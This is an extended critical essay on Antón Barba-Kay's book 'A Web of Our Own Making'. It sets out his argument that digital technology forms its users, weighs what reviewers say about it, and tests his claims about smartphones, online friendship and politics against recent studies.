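# Antón Barba-Kay's thesis on digital formation in A Web of Our Own Making

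## The book's thesis, structure and method

*A Web of Our Own Making: The Nature of Digital Formation* is a work of philosophy about what digital technology does to the people who use it. Cambridge University Press published it in May 2023. Antón Barba-Kay earned a doctorate at the University of Chicago's Committee on Social Thought, taught philosophy at Catholic University from 2013 to 2022, and then moved to Deep Springs College, a small liberal arts college in California.

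Barba-Kay argues that using digital technology changes what people want, what they attend to and what they take themselves to be, so it is not a neutral tool. According to a 2023 review in Public Discourse, he uses "digital technology" to mean standardized electronic information that travels over one massive network, so cars and home speakers on that network count as well as phones and laptops. "Digital formation", the phrase in the subtitle, can refer to how using this technology shapes people's habits, desires and self-understanding.

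### The neutrality view

Barba-Kay argues against the common view that technology is neutral and only its use matters. On this view, the same hammer can drive a nail or break a window, and the person holding it gets the credit or blame. The view has the merit of keeping responsibility with people, and it explains how one device can serve opposite ends.

Merion West's review of *A Web of Our Own Making* opens with a reply to the view that technology is neutral. When a child is given a hammer, the reviewer writes, everything starts to look like a nail, and soon there are dents and holes all over the house. The child still decides what to hit, but now sees a room full of things to hit. This is formation on a small scale. Some purposes come from having the tool, whereas the neutrality view assumes that people settle their purposes before reaching for one. Saying "it depends how you use it" therefore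 leaves out where the uses come from. This argument leaves the moral half of the neutrality view intact, since a person who breaks a window with a hammer is still to blame.

Barba-Kay accepts that all tools form their users to some extent. Matthew Stripling, reviewing the book in *The Review of Metaphysics* (2024), reports his example of the car. People wanted cars because they made travel easier, but they ended up with a different sense of distance and a different kind of city, and now can hardly imagine life without driving. Formation alone therefore does not set digital technology apart. Barba-Kay also claims that the largest problems with digital technology are problems "in kind", which come from its own structure and logic and would not go away if people had less of it.

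### Measurement joined to a medium

The introduction, *This Changes Everything (So What?)*, argues that digital technology differs in kind from other technologies. It starts from the odd fact that digital technology, considered as a tool, does nothing in particular. A wheel carries loads and a steam engine turns heat into motion, but a computer has no physical task of that sort, so there is no obvious limit on where people might use it.

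Barba-Kay then observes that much of digital technology's appeal is social. It links people into a single network and also engages them personally, responding to what they type, tap or say with what they seemed to want. A steam engine works the same way for every operator, whereas a search page responds differently to different people.

Each response a person makes to a device is information that the device can record and count. So the medium people use to keep in touch is also an instrument for measuring them. Barba-Kay regards this union of quantitative analysis with social life as the most distinctive and transformative feature of digital technology.

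A bathroom scale measures and an old telephone line carried conversations, but a social network does both. When someone posts a photograph, friends' approval arrives as a number that is both their reply and a measurement of it. If the person chooses the next photograph with that number in mind, formation has begun. In the first chapter, *Left to Our Own Devices*, Barba-Kay adds that digital technology makes images palpable, escapes limits of time and place, treats its users as customers and occupies their whole field of attention. Together, these features make it more like an environment than an instrument.

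Digital technology may differ from earlier media in kind, or only to a very large degree. Most of its features have precedents. Writing also has no fixed physical task, and broadcasters measured their audiences for decades, though they sampled households and could not adjust a programme to each viewer as it ran. The combination of these features seems new, applied to each individual and more or less at once. Whether the difference is one of kind or degree affects the remedy, because if the trouble is one of degree, lighter use might be harmless.

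*The Web of Narcissus*, an admiring review in American Affairs, answers the objection that television and the car raised the same worries by saying that a plant which thrives on four inches of water may drown in four feet. That is sensible, but it describes a difference in degree, while the book claims a difference in kind. The review also doubts that one diagnosis can fit all digital technology, since it would be strange to have the same anxieties about Excel as about Instagram. The book's claim is most convincing for social uses, which do combine measurement and medium, and much weaker for a spreadsheet that one person keeps on one computer.

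### Why this is not simple determinism

In his second chapter, *Led by Our Own Lights*, Barba-Kay rejects technological determinism, the view that technology develops along its own path and determines how society changes, though his thesis that devices remake desires can sound like it. He denies that technology is an independent cause and that its progress is inevitable. In his account, each new tool changes people's understanding of what is possible and what is necessary. He also denies that technology is foreign to who people "really" are. Modern ideas of equality and human rights, he argues, rest on industrialization, which made them workable, but few people who hold those ideals would say that machines imposed them.

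Barba-Kay's best illustration of how something optional becomes necessary without anyone forcing it is a passage about getting to work, which Daniel Witt quotes in Salvo's *Caught in a Web*. Once most people drive, driving becomes the norm. A person may still walk, but has to choose the harder way again every morning, with a car available and no shame in giving up. The effort and delay of the journey, once unavoidable, are now a personal preference, and people find it hard to keep up an effort that seems unnecessary. Each choice is free, yet almost everyone ends up driving. Stripling reports a related point about cities. After homes and shops have spread out to suit drivers, walkers have farther to go, so a lack of willpower is no longer the only obstacle.

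Barba-Kay distinguishes two speeds to explain why technology feels like an outside force when, in his view, it is not one. Technological time is the pace at which major discoveries arrive. Normal time, which he also calls moral time, is the slower pace at which settled norms and practices absorb them. When discoveries come faster than norms can adjust, people have tools but no customs for using them, and they experience this gap as something "technology" is doing to them. Stripling adopts the phrase "cultural indigestion" for this condition. Because the gap keeps widening, Barba-Kay expects modern societies to have permanent culture wars and to feel permanently estranged from their own tools.

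Barba-Kay thinks digital technology has changed life faster than any earlier technology. In a passage that appears in The European Conservative's *The Digital Apocalypse Is Here*, he notes that societies took decades or centuries to assimilate printing and firearms, while digital technology changed ordinary life within a couple of decades. He suggests that a twelve-year-old and a fifty-year-old today are arguably further apart than two Egyptians separated by a thousand years of pharaohs. The comparison is striking, but it is hard to know how anyone would check it.

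The account of the two speeds is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that digital technology differs in kind from earlier technologies. If the trouble comes from a mismatch of pace, then steam and electricity caused it too, and norms might eventually catch up, which would not help if the trouble lies in the structure of digital technology. Barba-Kay could reply that norms never catch up when acceleration is constant. As some evidence against that, the American Affairs reviewer describes dozens of American states passing laws to require age checks on adult websites and social media accounts, or to ban phones during the school day. These laws came late, but norms do seem to be catching up.

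Reviewers disagree about how much freedom the book's argument leaves people. Witt takes its message to be that nothing can be done, while the reviewer in The European Conservative insists that Barba-Kay does not think the future is determined. The most useful complaint comes from the American Affairs reviewer, who finds very little in the book about political economy, meaning who profits from digital products and under what laws. Barba-Kay instead emphasizes a "we" that includes every user, and he sees technology firms as largely answering a demand that users share. That is fair up to a point, but since he denies that technology causes things by itself, he should say more about the people who do, especially executives and legislators, who have more influence than individual users.

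### The plan of the book

The book has an introduction and five chapters. The introduction (pages 1 to 21) gives a dense overview of the whole argument. Chapter 1 (22 to 70) is partly a general lesson in media analysis, starting from the idea that each medium has incentives that favour some kinds of content over others. Barba-Kay compares digital media with earlier upheavals in the history of communication, asks what view of knowledge digital media promote, and arrives at his idea of a natural technology, one so intuitive that users do not notice how it changes their attention. Chapter 2 (71 to 87) presents the theory of technology in general.

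Chapter 3, *The Sound of Our Own Voice* (88 to 161), argues that digital technology is at odds with political life as such. Chapter 4, *Realities of Our Own Contrivance* (162 to 247), examines what people count as real and worth pursuing, and is organized around the ideals of frictionlessness, obedience and perfection. Chapter 5, *From My Inbox* (248 to 256), is a reply from an imaginary skeptic.

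Chapters 3 and 4 take up 160 of the book's 256 pages, while the theory of technology, on which the defence against determinism depends, gets 17. The reviewer for *Theological Librarianship* considers the politics chapter an outlier that does little for the overall argument and might have made a separate book. The reviewer may well be right about how the chapters fit together, but the criticism is less persuasive as a comment on the book's subject, because the introduction's central claim is about social life, and politics is social life on its largest scale.

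### The method and its critics

Barba-Kay's aim, stated on page 4, is "to call things by their name", because he believes that what people fail to state clearly ends up dominating them. He puts description ahead of policy for two reasons. A glance at a notification takes a second or two, and no single glance seems to matter, so the effects appear only in the aggregate, where nobody feels responsible for them. His generation is also the last that will remember life without the internet. The little practical advice he offers in the introduction is to stop or not start, and if neither is possible, to keep trying to think about what you are doing.

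Barba-Kay looks for long-term principles rather than reviewing products. In a post for the Page 99 Test blog, Barba-Kay (2023) compares writing the book to aiming at a moving target, and mentions that ChatGPT appeared as soon as he had submitted the final manuscript. He doubts that anyone will be thinking about Instagram or ChatGPT in twenty or thirty years, but hopes people will still be thinking about his book, because he has tried to identify the deepest trends beneath such products. An argument of this sort stays relevant after an app disappears, and it is also hard to refute, because the success or failure of any one product hardly counts against it.

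Barba-Kay supports his argument mostly with examples from popular culture, Greek mythology and history. He also uses some social science and psychology but, as Witt says, he does so to build a philosophy of the internet. The passage about walking to work is typical. It contains no survey or experiment, and readers test it by asking whether they recognize the experience. Their recognition can show that the experience is real and makes sense, but not how many people share it or how strong it is. It is also a poor guide to causes, since a person who recognizes a loss of concentration may be wrong about what caused it.

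The *Theological Librarianship* reviewer admires the book but finds its argument sometimes hard to follow, and says it may take two or three readings. The reviewer also complains that key terms shift or go unexplained, and that more footnotes would have clarified them and exposed the philosophical assumptions. Tara Isabella Burton (2023), in The New Atlantis' *Clicks of Desire*, calls the book "citation-rich", which is compatible with this complaint because Barba-Kay can cite a great deal and still leave a word like "natural" or "dehumanizing" undefined.

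The same reviewer also has a deeper complaint, wondering whether the argument covers people with no significant access to digital technology and whether non-Western philosophers would even put the question in the same way. Barba-Kay writes as an American scholar of Western philosophy, and what he describes will be most familiar to people in affluent countries. This matters because so much of his evidence consists of what "we" will recognize, which reaches only about as far as the experiences his readers share. Barba-Kay could answer that his claims concern the structure of the technology, which is the same everywhere. Even if it is, formation also depends on the habits and institutions that people bring to the technology, and those differ a great deal between, say, a Californian college and a village that shares a few phones.

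### Condemning a change that is hard to judge

On page 4, in a sentence that The Gospel Coalition's reviewer quotes, Barba-Kay writes, "I regard the digital revolution as a basically dehumanizing force." In his blog post, he instead says that digital technology changes older values, practices and relationships so much that it is "almost impossible to judge" whether lives are radically improving or deteriorating. If that is so hard to judge, it is unclear on what grounds he calls the digital revolution dehumanizing.

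The blog post is a simplified account, so it would be unfair to rely heavily on its wording, but the introduction raises the same difficulty. The Public Discourse reviewer cites its caveats that what people have identified as "humanity" is variable and that "there can be no neutral measure of what is good for us". The reviewer objects that without a stable human nature there is nothing for a technology to dehumanize, and adds that Barba-Kay elsewhere writes of "our dignity as human beings" as if he did believe in such a nature.

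One defence is that the two statements concern different things. A linguist can be sure that a village lost its dialect when its young people left for the city, yet have no idea whether the villagers are better off. Barba-Kay could likewise be confident that digital technology weakens something human but unsure whether its overall effect is good or bad. This reading fits his admission, reported by the Gospel Coalition reviewer, that digital technology improves lives in particular ways. The word "basically" fits this reading less well, because it sounds like a judgment of the overall effect.

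Barba-Kay could also say that people without a neutral measure can still judge by the standards of the life they know, and he writes as someone who remembers life before the internet. But his second chapter could undermine this defence. A weaver in 1820 could have called the factory dehumanizing by the standards of the village, and might have been right by those standards. If Barba-Kay is correct, though, industrialization also helped to produce the ideals of equality and human rights by which people now judge factories. Someone who grew up online could likewise reply that digital technology is helping to produce the standards by which people will judge it.

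Barba-Kay needs a standard that outlasts changes of custom if "dehumanizing" is to have a definite meaning, and there are signs that he has one. The review in *Theological Librarianship* cites page 185, where he urges readers to hold out for encounters with something beyond themselves. Burton calls him "seemingly a moral realist", meaning someone who thinks that moral truths hold whatever people believe, and finds that the book is based on an idea of love as attention to what lies outside the self. By that standard, a technology dehumanizes people to the extent that it turns them back toward their own preferences and away from whatever they did not choose. A former colleague, reviewing the book in *The Point*, suspects that Barba-Kay underestimates the staying power of human nature. On this reading, the doubt is about how far dehumanization can go.

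Barba-Kay can then hold both statements if he qualifies each one. Human nature varies except in its need for such encounters, and the overall balance of gains and losses is almost impossible to judge. The condemnation now depends on the more ordinary question of whether people mostly meet others online or mostly meet themselves. The answer may well be different for a phone, a friendship and a recommendation system.

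## The smartphone as a natural technology

Many people would think of the smartphone first as an example of digital technology, so it is a good test of Barba-Kay's claim that this technology is "natural". He contrasts it with literacy, which he describes as a laborious achievement. Children need years of practice to read fluently, whereas a screen holds their attention at once. Software companies call such products "intuitive", and he thinks the word is accurate because a screen appeals directly to the capacity to pay attention, which people have before anyone teaches them anything. Stripling notes that even toddlers can use the interface. A two-year-old who cannot read a newspaper can still swipe to the next video.

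The contrast is weaker than it looks, because adults do a lot of reading on their phones, and a toddler who can find a video still cannot answer a text message. Television also held people's attention without training, but it did not respond to its viewers. Stripling lists responsiveness as a separate part of what "natural" means: a person can send an email or buy groceries with one click, so the device feels like an extension of the will. A phone is unusual in being as easy to watch as television while also responding immediately.

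Barba-Kay worries about what happens to attention when it takes no effort. A pianist can become absorbed in a concerto, but only after years of practice. Barba-Kay thinks using a device imitates this absorption without requiring any skill, and Witt reports that he compares it to junk food, which people keep craving because it does not satisfy them. The reviewer in The European Conservative describes someone in bed who decides to watch one more YouTube video, looks up two hours later and may feel guilty, which they would not after reading late. The guilt is weak evidence for Barba-Kay's view, since people have learned to admire reading and might feel just as bad after staying up with a poor thriller. The lost two hours are better evidence, because the person meant to watch for only a few minutes.

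### Six features of digital media

In his first chapter, Barba-Kay attributes the power of digital technology mainly to six features, and a phone has all of them. Digital technology organizes culture in a new way. On a phone, this could mean that news, music, maps and family photographs, which once came from a newsstand, a record shop, a glovebox and an album, are now together on one screen. Digital technology also joins medium and tool, which is how it comes to measure the people who communicate through it. Friends can discuss dinner on a phone and then use the same phone to book the table. Digital technology also makes images palpable, so people can pinch a photograph to enlarge it or drag a map with a finger.

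Digital technology frees its users from limits of time and place. A passenger on a bus can watch a match that ended the night before in another country. The technology also treats its users as customers, even in a meditation app, which may offer a free trial and ask for a rating. Finally, it occupies the whole field of attention. A newspaper reader had to put the paper down to answer the telephone, but a call on a smartphone can cover the article.

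Some of these features justify the word "natural" better than others. Palpable images do so well, since children handle objects long before they can read, but treating users as customers does not, because it comes from how companies make money. The American Affairs reviewer mentions the Light Phone, a deliberately limited handset, and says that people who once pitied its users have begun to envy them. The Light Phone suggests that designers can leave out some of the six features and still sell a working phone. Barba-Kay traces the largest problems to the structure of digital technology, but at least one of his six features seems to depend on how companies choose to sell it.

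### The phone as a mirror

Throughout the book, Barba-Kay compares digital technology to a mirror. According to the reviewer in *The Point*, a phone shows its owners the world they want to see while hiding its own presence and effects. The *American Affairs* reviewer observes that a dark phone screen briefly reflects its owner's face, then lights up with that person's interests and preoccupations, neatly arranged. People look into a mirror without looking at the glass, and they similarly use a phone while rarely thinking about the towers, cables and satellites that make it work.

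Apple has described this as a goal. When it introduced the iPad 3, in a statement quoted by The Gospel Coalition's reviewer, the company said that technology is at its best when it is "invisible" and people are conscious only of what they are doing. Most people would say the same of glasses, which bring everything into focus alike. A phone, however, shows each person a different selection of things to look at, and a user who forgets about the device can easily forget that there was a selection.

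The American Affairs reviewer argues that ordinary mirrors encouraged vanity by tempting people to take their reflection for their true self, and that the front-facing camera did the same on a larger scale. People could now adjust the reflection with a filter and show it to others.

The best evidence for the mirror comparison is *The Point* reviewer's account of waking up. Before smartphones, the reviewer's mornings varied. The reviewer might say something sweet or ridiculous to a sleepy spouse and judge the light through the window, or jump up to take the dog out. Now every morning begins with reaching for the phone, which may show texts from friends who stay up later, activity on Twitter, a contested election or a basketball score. Each check has a decent reason, such as courtesy to a friend who has done something impressive, although the reviewer admits to wanting to know whether anyone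 has noticed the reviewer's tweets. On reflection, the routine looks strange. The reviewer types "lol" with a blank face and a toothbrush in the mouth, reads news that will later seem forgettable, and sometimes feels as if regaining consciousness when starting to talk to a child at breakfast.

This account supports the claim about hidden effects. No single check of the phone seems to change anything, yet mornings that used to differ have become the same. The account fits less well with the idea that a phone shows people only their own wishes, since the texts come from real friends and the reader's hopes don't change the election result. The effects also aren't completely hidden, because the reviewer noticed them after stopping to look. The publisher's description of *A Web of Our Own Making* is more careful on this point and says that a natural technology conceals the *extent* to which it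 transforms attention. That claim is consistent with people complaining about their phones all the time.

### Why opting out is hard

Barba-Kay uses friction (the effort, delay or resistance involved in doing something) to explain why people who notice these effects mostly carry on as before. In the passage that Witt quotes, he bases this argument on the example of a walker in a world of cars, who needs "cussed stoicism" to keep choosing an effort that now feels arbitrary. Barba-Kay thinks people find such effort unbearable, and he concludes that once friction becomes optional, "it is no longer a living option."

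People face this choice far more often with a phone than with a car. People at a bus stop once had little to do but wait. Now anyone who just wants to wait has to decide not to take out the phone, and decide again when it buzzes. *The Point*'s reviewer says, without giving a source, that the average American checks a phone every six minutes, or about 160 times in a sixteen-hour day. Giving in also has less of a downside than it does for the walker. Barba-Kay observes that it is hard to feel any downside to being online, because people are only ever online for the moment.

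Some of the difficulty of going without a smartphone has nothing to do with willpower. Barba-Kay adds that in an emergency such as a pandemic, what is technically possible turns out to be necessary. During Covid many restaurants replaced paper menus with codes to scan, and the American Affairs reviewer recalls how tired people became of such measures once they seemed permanent. If the code is the only menu, even a determined diner needs help to order without a phone. A restaurant can solve this problem by printing menus, but printed menus don't help the person at the bus stop.

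The weakest step in the argument is the claim that people cannot bear unnecessary effort. People run marathons and bake their own bread, and many seem to enjoy it. Barba-Kay replies that the meaning of such effort has changed. In a passage that appears in *The Point*, he says that people must now prefer offline friction for its own sake, as a kind of "attentional spinach", and that the wish to be analogue is itself a product of digital life. The reviewer offers a personal example in support, describing running as one way to get offline in the morning, then posting the run on Strava, an app for sharing workouts. Burton gives a commercial example in *The New Atlantis*, describing expensive scented candles as part of an industry that sells people a customized version of the material world.

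Barba-Kay is right, almost by definition, that digital life produces the wish to be offline, since nobody could want to be offline before there was anything to be offline from. But that does not make the wish futile. Someone who lives beside a motorway wants quiet because of the traffic, and if they move to a village, the quiet they get is real. Likewise, the reviewer could leave the phone at home and run without recording anything.

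Effort also feels less arbitrary when other people share it. Deep Springs, the college where Barba-Kay teaches, has fewer than thirty students, who govern themselves. *The Point*'s reviewer, who was twice a visiting professor there, reports that the students had banned the internet both times. Under such a ban, a student does not have to decide again every morning to stay offline. The school phone bans passed by some American states work in a similar way. Deep Springs also has the unusual advantage of being in a desert valley with no mobile signal. Even so, the reviewer, whom the ban did not cover, has checked email there while a child fed alfalfa to a horse. The reviewer also carries a phone into the mountains for its maps and expects the next one to have a satellite connection, which will make being out of contact on the summit a choice, like walking to work.

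### The dispute over "natural"

Barba-Kay uses "natural" in several senses. According to Stripling, these include ease of use, responsiveness, and the way digital technology hides its hardware and becomes people's model of neutral, objective thought. In his blog post, Barba-Kay says that a natural technology is erasing the boundaries between human nature and human design. He expects people to lose their traditions and customs as a result, since these come to look arbitrary when seen "through a digital lens". For example, a family that never answers the phone during dinner may come to see this custom as just one option among many.

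The reviewer in *The Point* doubts that "natural" is the right word, and worries that it concedes the idea of nature to the technology executives Barba-Kay is criticizing. The reviewer would prefer to call digital technology neither natural nor unnatural, and doubts that anyone can drive nature out, citing Horace's line that it returns even if you expel it with a pitchfork. The review also suggests that Barba-Kay may overestimate the power of technology companies, and mentions an iPad Pro commercial that horrified so many people in May 2024 that Apple apologized. The apology shows that people still object to some visions of technology, but not that they would give up their iPads.

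The worry about giving companies the word "natural" is partly about presentation. Barba-Kay does not mean that phones belong to human nature or that they are good for people, and he often puts the word in quotation marks. Still, a company could happily quote the phrase "our first natural technology", much as companies already advertise their products as intuitive. The doubt about human nature is more serious. In his second chapter, Barba-Kay denies that technology is external to human nature, and if people have always remade themselves with their tools, it is unclear what boundary digital technology could be erasing. He answers, in a line *The Point* quotes, that only recently have human beings become "the objects of deliberate design". Cars changed people by accident, while software designers study users in order to change what they do. That is a real difference, but advertisers were doing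 something similar long before the smartphone.

Barba-Kay also takes the idea of a vanishing boundary too far. In a passage that the American Affairs reviewer quotes, he says that if people spend most of their waking hours on their devices, it makes no decisive difference whether the devices are physically implanted in them. But it makes a large difference to anyone who wants to stop using them, because a college can ban the internet and a family can leave its phones in a drawer, while nobody can simply put an implant away.

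The descriptive part of the account holds up against these objections. Phones are easy to use and hold attention without training, and people tend to overlook how much their habits have changed. *The Point*'s reviewer ends by conceding the "practical force" of the idea, because a permanent human nature is little comfort to someone who cannot put the phone down. The larger historical claim, that the line between human nature and human design is disappearing, is much less secure.

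### The advice to refuse

Barba-Kay's only advice, which he calls "the wisdom of fools", is "If you've started, stop; if you haven't, don't". Failing that, he says, readers should keep thinking. Near the end of the book he goes further and says people can use digital technology ethically only if they choose "to disobey it, to walk away."

Reviewers have read this advice differently. In Salvo, Witt finds a call to resist in the book but no solution. Burton, in The New Atlantis, finds at least "the possibility of a personal way out", and thinks Barba-Kay presents it as an existential choice, weightier than breaking an addiction or looking after one's wellness. They disagree less than they seem to, since Witt is mostly asking what could change society and Burton what one person could do. Barba-Kay himself says that walking away will be neither a permanent nor a widespread solution, which agrees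 with Witt about society but still allows the personal way out that Burton describes. The American Affairs reviewer compares refusal to the life of the early monks, who served civilization by renouncing Rome, but points out that most people will never be monks and still need laws.

Strictly speaking, refusal is consistent with the claim that opting out is barely possible, because the friction argument is a prediction about what most people will do, and Barba-Kay says in the same passage that "you can always hold out". The stronger statement about the only ethical use is harder to defend. A nurse whose hospital sends out shifts through an app cannot stop using it without losing her job, and calling her use unethical would be harsh. The advice to keep thinking suits her better, and *The Point* reviewer's second look at an ordinary morning shows that people can follow it.

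If digital life produces the wish to be offline, refusing the phone might be one more digital habit. Barba-Kay seems to anticipate this. He tells readers not to fight digital technology directly, because it also shapes the fight, and to "change the subject altogether". The *Theological Librarianship* reviewer similarly says that Barba-Kay wants people to reject the contrast between virtual and real, and thinks the book goes deeper than guides to unplugging. On this view, a father who counts his screen-free hours is still thinking about the screen, but he would change the subject if he forgot his phone because he was building a treehouse with his daughter. This kind of refusal is coherent but hard to do on purpose. The friction argument also implies that most people who try it alone will give in, so it supports shared rules like the one at Deep Springs better than it supports advice to individual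 readers.

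## Online friendship and politics

People who give up their phones may also lose touch with the friends and relatives they reach through them, and Barba-Kay discusses these relationships in his third chapter. For the Page 99 Test, a blog that asks authors whether page 99 represents their book, he discussed a passage that starts from two harmless uses of the internet, catching up with an old friend and speaking to grandchildren on Skype. Both supplement a relationship that exists mainly offline. But he argues that frequent contact at a distance also makes it easier to move away, keep neighbours at arm's length and spend more time "entertained alone", so the supplement easily becomes a substitute.

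Suppose a woman gets a job offer in a city four hundred miles from her parents. She might refuse if she could only keep in touch by monthly letter, but she accepts because her children can see their grandparents on a screen every Sunday. Everyone enjoys the calls, which supplement their remaining visits. The calls also replace the lunches the family would have had if she had stayed, though nobody in the family chose calls over lunches.

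This is why Barba-Kay calls the internet "a social lubricant, and therefore a social solvent". In his view, it loosens ties by making contact easy. The American Affairs reviewer likewise says that friction provides "stickiness", because people come to depend on one another by putting up with one another's presence. If this is right, a better video link would not help and might make things worse.

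The same reviewer borrows a commercial explanation of the slide from Joshua Mitchell. Many technologies begin as supplements for people who lack some ordinary ability, but profits depend on mass production, so companies then sell them to everybody as cheaper and easier than the real thing. A video link for a housebound grandmother, for example, becomes a reason for healthy relatives not to visit. Neither explanation applies only to digital technology, since the telephone and cheap flights also made it easier to live far from home.

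### Does online contact displace meeting in person?

Easier contact removes one reason for living nearby, but this conceptual point does not show that people actually see less of each other. Some would have moved anyway, and for them a video call is only a gain. Whether online contact displaces meeting in person is an empirical question, and for a long time researchers had little evidence on it. Hall and Liu (2022), in *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being*, found very little direct or causal evidence that time on social media replaces time spent face to face, and thought it more likely that social media displaces other media.

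A randomized trial has since supplied some causal evidence. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) recruited 467 people who agreed to let an app block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and use the internet on other devices. One group, chosen at random, began at once, and the other began two weeks later. During the first two weeks, average daily screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161 in the group that began at once and barely changed in the waiting group.

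Participants reported spending more time in "the offline world", an index covering socializing in person, exercise, nature, hobbies and reading books. This rose by 0.70 standard deviations of the individual changes, which is fairly large. Time spent on news, television and YouTube fell by 0.41 on the same scale. Time spent talking and texting with others, on any device, did not change significantly.

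The last result matters most for page 99. People saw more of each other without calling or texting each other less, so conversation with friends was probably not what had been taking up their time. The trial supports Barba-Kay's remark about being entertained alone much better than his example of the grandchildren. Even that support is limited, because the researchers relied on people's own estimates of their time, built the index after seeing the data, and calculated these changes by comparing people before and after the block, without a control group. Only 119 of the 467 kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days, which fits what Barba-Kay says about how hard it is to opt out. Two weeks is also too short to show whether anyone would move to another city.

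For families, the best recent evidence comes from *Older parent–adult child contact and proximity across Europe* (Arpino, Tosi and Bordone, 2026), which used two surveys from 2020 to 2022, with 32,340 and 13,832 parents aged sixty or over in 23 countries. In Spain, Italy and Cyprus, 60 to 80 percent of parents saw a child more than once a week, compared with 23 to 30 percent in the Nordic countries and France. Video calls more than once a week were uncommon everywhere, and in several countries fewer than one parent in ten made them that often, even during the pandemic. Arpino and colleagues conclude that digital contact seems to supplement visits and phone calls rather than replace them.

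That counts against any simple account of displacement, and it suggests that the Skype call to the grandchildren is less typical than it sounds. But each survey covers a single point in time, and Barba-Kay is describing a gradual change over years. The surveys would record the woman with the job offer as a daughter who lives far away and calls often, but her parents' answers wouldn't show whether the calls had helped her to leave.

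Distance does seem to reduce contact of every kind. *Connections & Relationships*, published by AARP, an American organization for older people, found that 16 percent of grandparents whose grandchildren live at least 500 miles away are only infrequently in touch by phone, text, mail and similar means, compared with 4 percent of those with grandchildren within a mile. If calls made up for missed visits, one would expect the reverse. Barba-Kay could fairly cite this, though families that were never emotionally close may also be more willing to live apart.

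### A face that cannot blush

People may behave differently online even when they talk as much as they would in person. In a passage that The Point's reviewer quotes, Barba-Kay calls the internet "an essentially shameless medium" because its users see without being seen. He describes shame as the experience of seeing others see us, and also as a bodily response, as when people blush or hang their heads. Online, he says, people show "a face that cannot blush". For example, a man typing an insult does not see the other person flinch, and nobody is watching him.

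*The Sound of My Own Voice* (Barba-Kay, 2019), an essay whose title Barba-Kay adapted for this chapter, explains how a medium can be shameless even though many people use it to shame each other. An accuser who never has to face the accused feels little restraint, while the accused may have private details exposed to a huge audience. Barba-Kay adds that many online bullies are pleasant in person, and compares them to dogs that bark from behind a fence and drivers who become tyrants at the wheel. The comparison with drivers is a good one, but it suggests that any barrier, including a windscreen, can have this effect.

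The claim applies best to strangers. People on a video call can see each other's faces, and someone who is rude in a family group chat will see the same relatives at Christmas. The American Affairs reviewer considers such chats, which have limited membership and inside jokes, very different from platforms where everyone competes for everyone else's attention.

Barba-Kay also admits that being seen can be hard to bear. He writes that he has been living in an isolated community of about forty people, where it is wonderful to belong but "terrible to feel at every moment under the scrutiny of knowing eyes". This admission somewhat weakens his argument, because the scrutiny that restrains cruelty also punishes harmless differences. A gay teenager in a village of that size may badly want somewhere to talk where nobody knows her parents. Burton, in The New Atlantis, grants that online life at its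 best allows communities based on love and mutuality rather than mere circumstance, and a chance to dismantle hierarchies of birth. Barba-Kay might reply that belonging and scrutiny come together, so that anyone who escapes one loses the other, but the teenager may not have had much belonging to lose.

### The wish to escape politics

Barba-Kay extends his argument about friendship to politics by asking what a community is. He thinks it requires a setting where people "must inescapably work out" their differences about shared concerns. Two neighbours who disagree about a road have to settle the matter because both will drive on it, whereas two strangers who disagree on X can mute each other. He concludes that "online community" is a contradiction in terms, and that people who speak warmly of it do so because the phrase reminds them of offline communities. This goes too far. Wikipedia's volunteer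 editors can leave, as neighbours can, but they too have to agree on something shared, which is what an article will say.

Barba-Kay says in his blog post that new media reward people for choosing for themselves and give little weight to the legitimacy of institutions or the authority of particular people. An institution has legitimacy when people accept even the decisions they disagree with, as the losing side normally does after an election. Online, a person who dislikes an answer can usually find another one. In his 2019 essay in The Point, he argues that modern science makes this worse, because nobody can check more than a small part of it and everyone has to trust many authorities.

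In the essay, Barba-Kay attributes much of the trouble to lost context. People judge a remark by who is speaking, to whom and in what tone, and online they often know none of this. Trolling works because readers cannot tell whether the troll is serious. Facts seem to need no context, so people argue about facts instead. He gives the example of opponents of carbon limits, who could say that other goods matter more but prefer to say that the science is false. Two sides that rank goods differently can bargain, but bargaining is much harder if each thinks the other is lying about the facts.

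Barba-Kay says the strongest political desire that emerges from the internet is "the desire to escape from politics altogether". By politics he means dealing with people one cannot avoid. Much of the internet consists of political argument, but a person who posts an opinion to nobody in particular is not dealing with such people. He therefore thinks the internet makes political form of any kind less coherent, and that asking whether it is good for democracy misses the point.

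Barba-Kay's main American example is Donald Trump, whom he calls "our first internet president" in the essay. John Kerry's presidential campaign suffered badly when he said he had been for something before he was against it, whereas Trump could reverse a statement about Russia within a day with little damage to himself, because the next headline had already replaced it. Barba-Kay concedes that Trump became famous on television and that other conditions also contributed to his success. One politician is not enough evidence of what a medium does to politics in general, and comparing several countries would strengthen the argument.

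### China and the claim of incoherence

In 2019 Barba-Kay left open whether digital media favour democracy or despotism. In the book he calls China "the first fully developed digitocracy", a totalitarian regime that rests on technical control and on making its citizens visible to the state. China also appears in the summary of his third chapter as a candidate for the internet's own "political form".

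Digital tools seem to have made China's political form stronger rather than incoherent. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, describes Chinese officials using big data, artificial intelligence and networked devices to monitor and control society. It also describes Xi Jinping's emphasis on "internet sovereignty", the principle that national governments make the rules for the web.

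Barba-Kay can reconcile the two claims if incoherence refers to political life and not to the power of the state. A regime that governs by technical control does not need citizens to work out their differences, so they get order without politics, which is one way of escaping politics. But disorder in Washington and order in Beijing would then both confirm the theory, and it is unclear what kind of regime could count against it. Much of China's control also depends on a ruling party and a police force that are older than the internet, so China may be better evidence of what an existing state can do with the internet than of where the internet leads by itself.

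"Fully developed" may also be too strong. Kuo (2026), in *Transcript*, introduces a podcast interview with Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo, whose book *Governing Digital China* examines how the state governs a digital ecosystem that it depends on but does not fully own and can never fully control. Such a government presumably has to take some account of companies and users, which leaves more room for politics than "digitocracy" suggests.

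### "Tech will replace culture"

Barba-Kay sums up the loss as "tech will replace culture", and says that he is simplifying a bit. By culture he means inherited customs, which he thinks a natural technology leads people to see as mere options. A village once had its own ways of courting, but on a dating app each person sets an age range and a distance, and the old custom can fade without anyone attacking it. Barba-Kay calls digital culture "uprooted and uprooting", but he sees the appeal, since loosening the hold of place and history lets people "begin again".

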